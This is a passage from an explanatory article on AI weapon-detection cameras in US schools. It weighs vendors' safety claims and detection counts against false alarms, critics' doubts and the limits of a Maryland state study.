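The companies and districts argue that a few seconds or minutes of warning can save lives. If a camera picks up a rifle in the car park, the school can lock its doors before the attacker reaches them. Without a detector, the first warning may be a gunshot. A false alarm frightens people and occasionally puts them in danger, but a missed attack can kill many. Anyone who considers a missed attack sufficiently worse than a false alarm can defend a system in which most alerts are false.

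Many schools have accepted AI weapon detection. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts have used its technology, and ZeroEyes has customers in 48 states. Baltimore County pays $560,000 a year for the monitoring service, about $5 per student. Its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the system within days of the Kenwood incident, according to GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. County councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for a review of the system, later said officials had shown him cases in which it helped prevent bad outcomes. Some parents also support the technology. Kylee Ciullo, whose complaint about the clarinet lockdown was that the school hadn't told families about the costume, told WKMG News 6 that she believed in it.

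AI systems have also reportedly detected real guns. ZeroEyes says that it detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. That would be a serious result, since any of them might have been intended for a shooting.

ZeroEyes's count of weapons detected doesn't show how many lives the system saved. The count comes from the company, and "weapons" could include guns that posed no threat or that someone had already noticed. There is also no count of the weapons the system missed. To measure the benefit, we would need to know how many of the guns staff would have found anyway, how many of the people carrying them meant harm, and how much earlier the warning came. David Riedman, who founded a database of American school shootings, calls these systems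 "unproven technologies" sold with a promise of certainty. He worked briefly for ZeroEyes, which ended his employment in 2023, so he isn't neutral either.

Maryland may be a more independent source. A 2025 law led to a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in the state's public middle and high schools and report them quickly to the police. The interim report from MCSS (2025), the state body responsible for school safety, describes the first year as a foundational assessment. Comparing methods of detection is a narrower task than measuring whether they prevent injuries. State law protects information about individual schools, so the published reports will leave it out, and parents at Kenwood won't be able to look up how the system has performed there.
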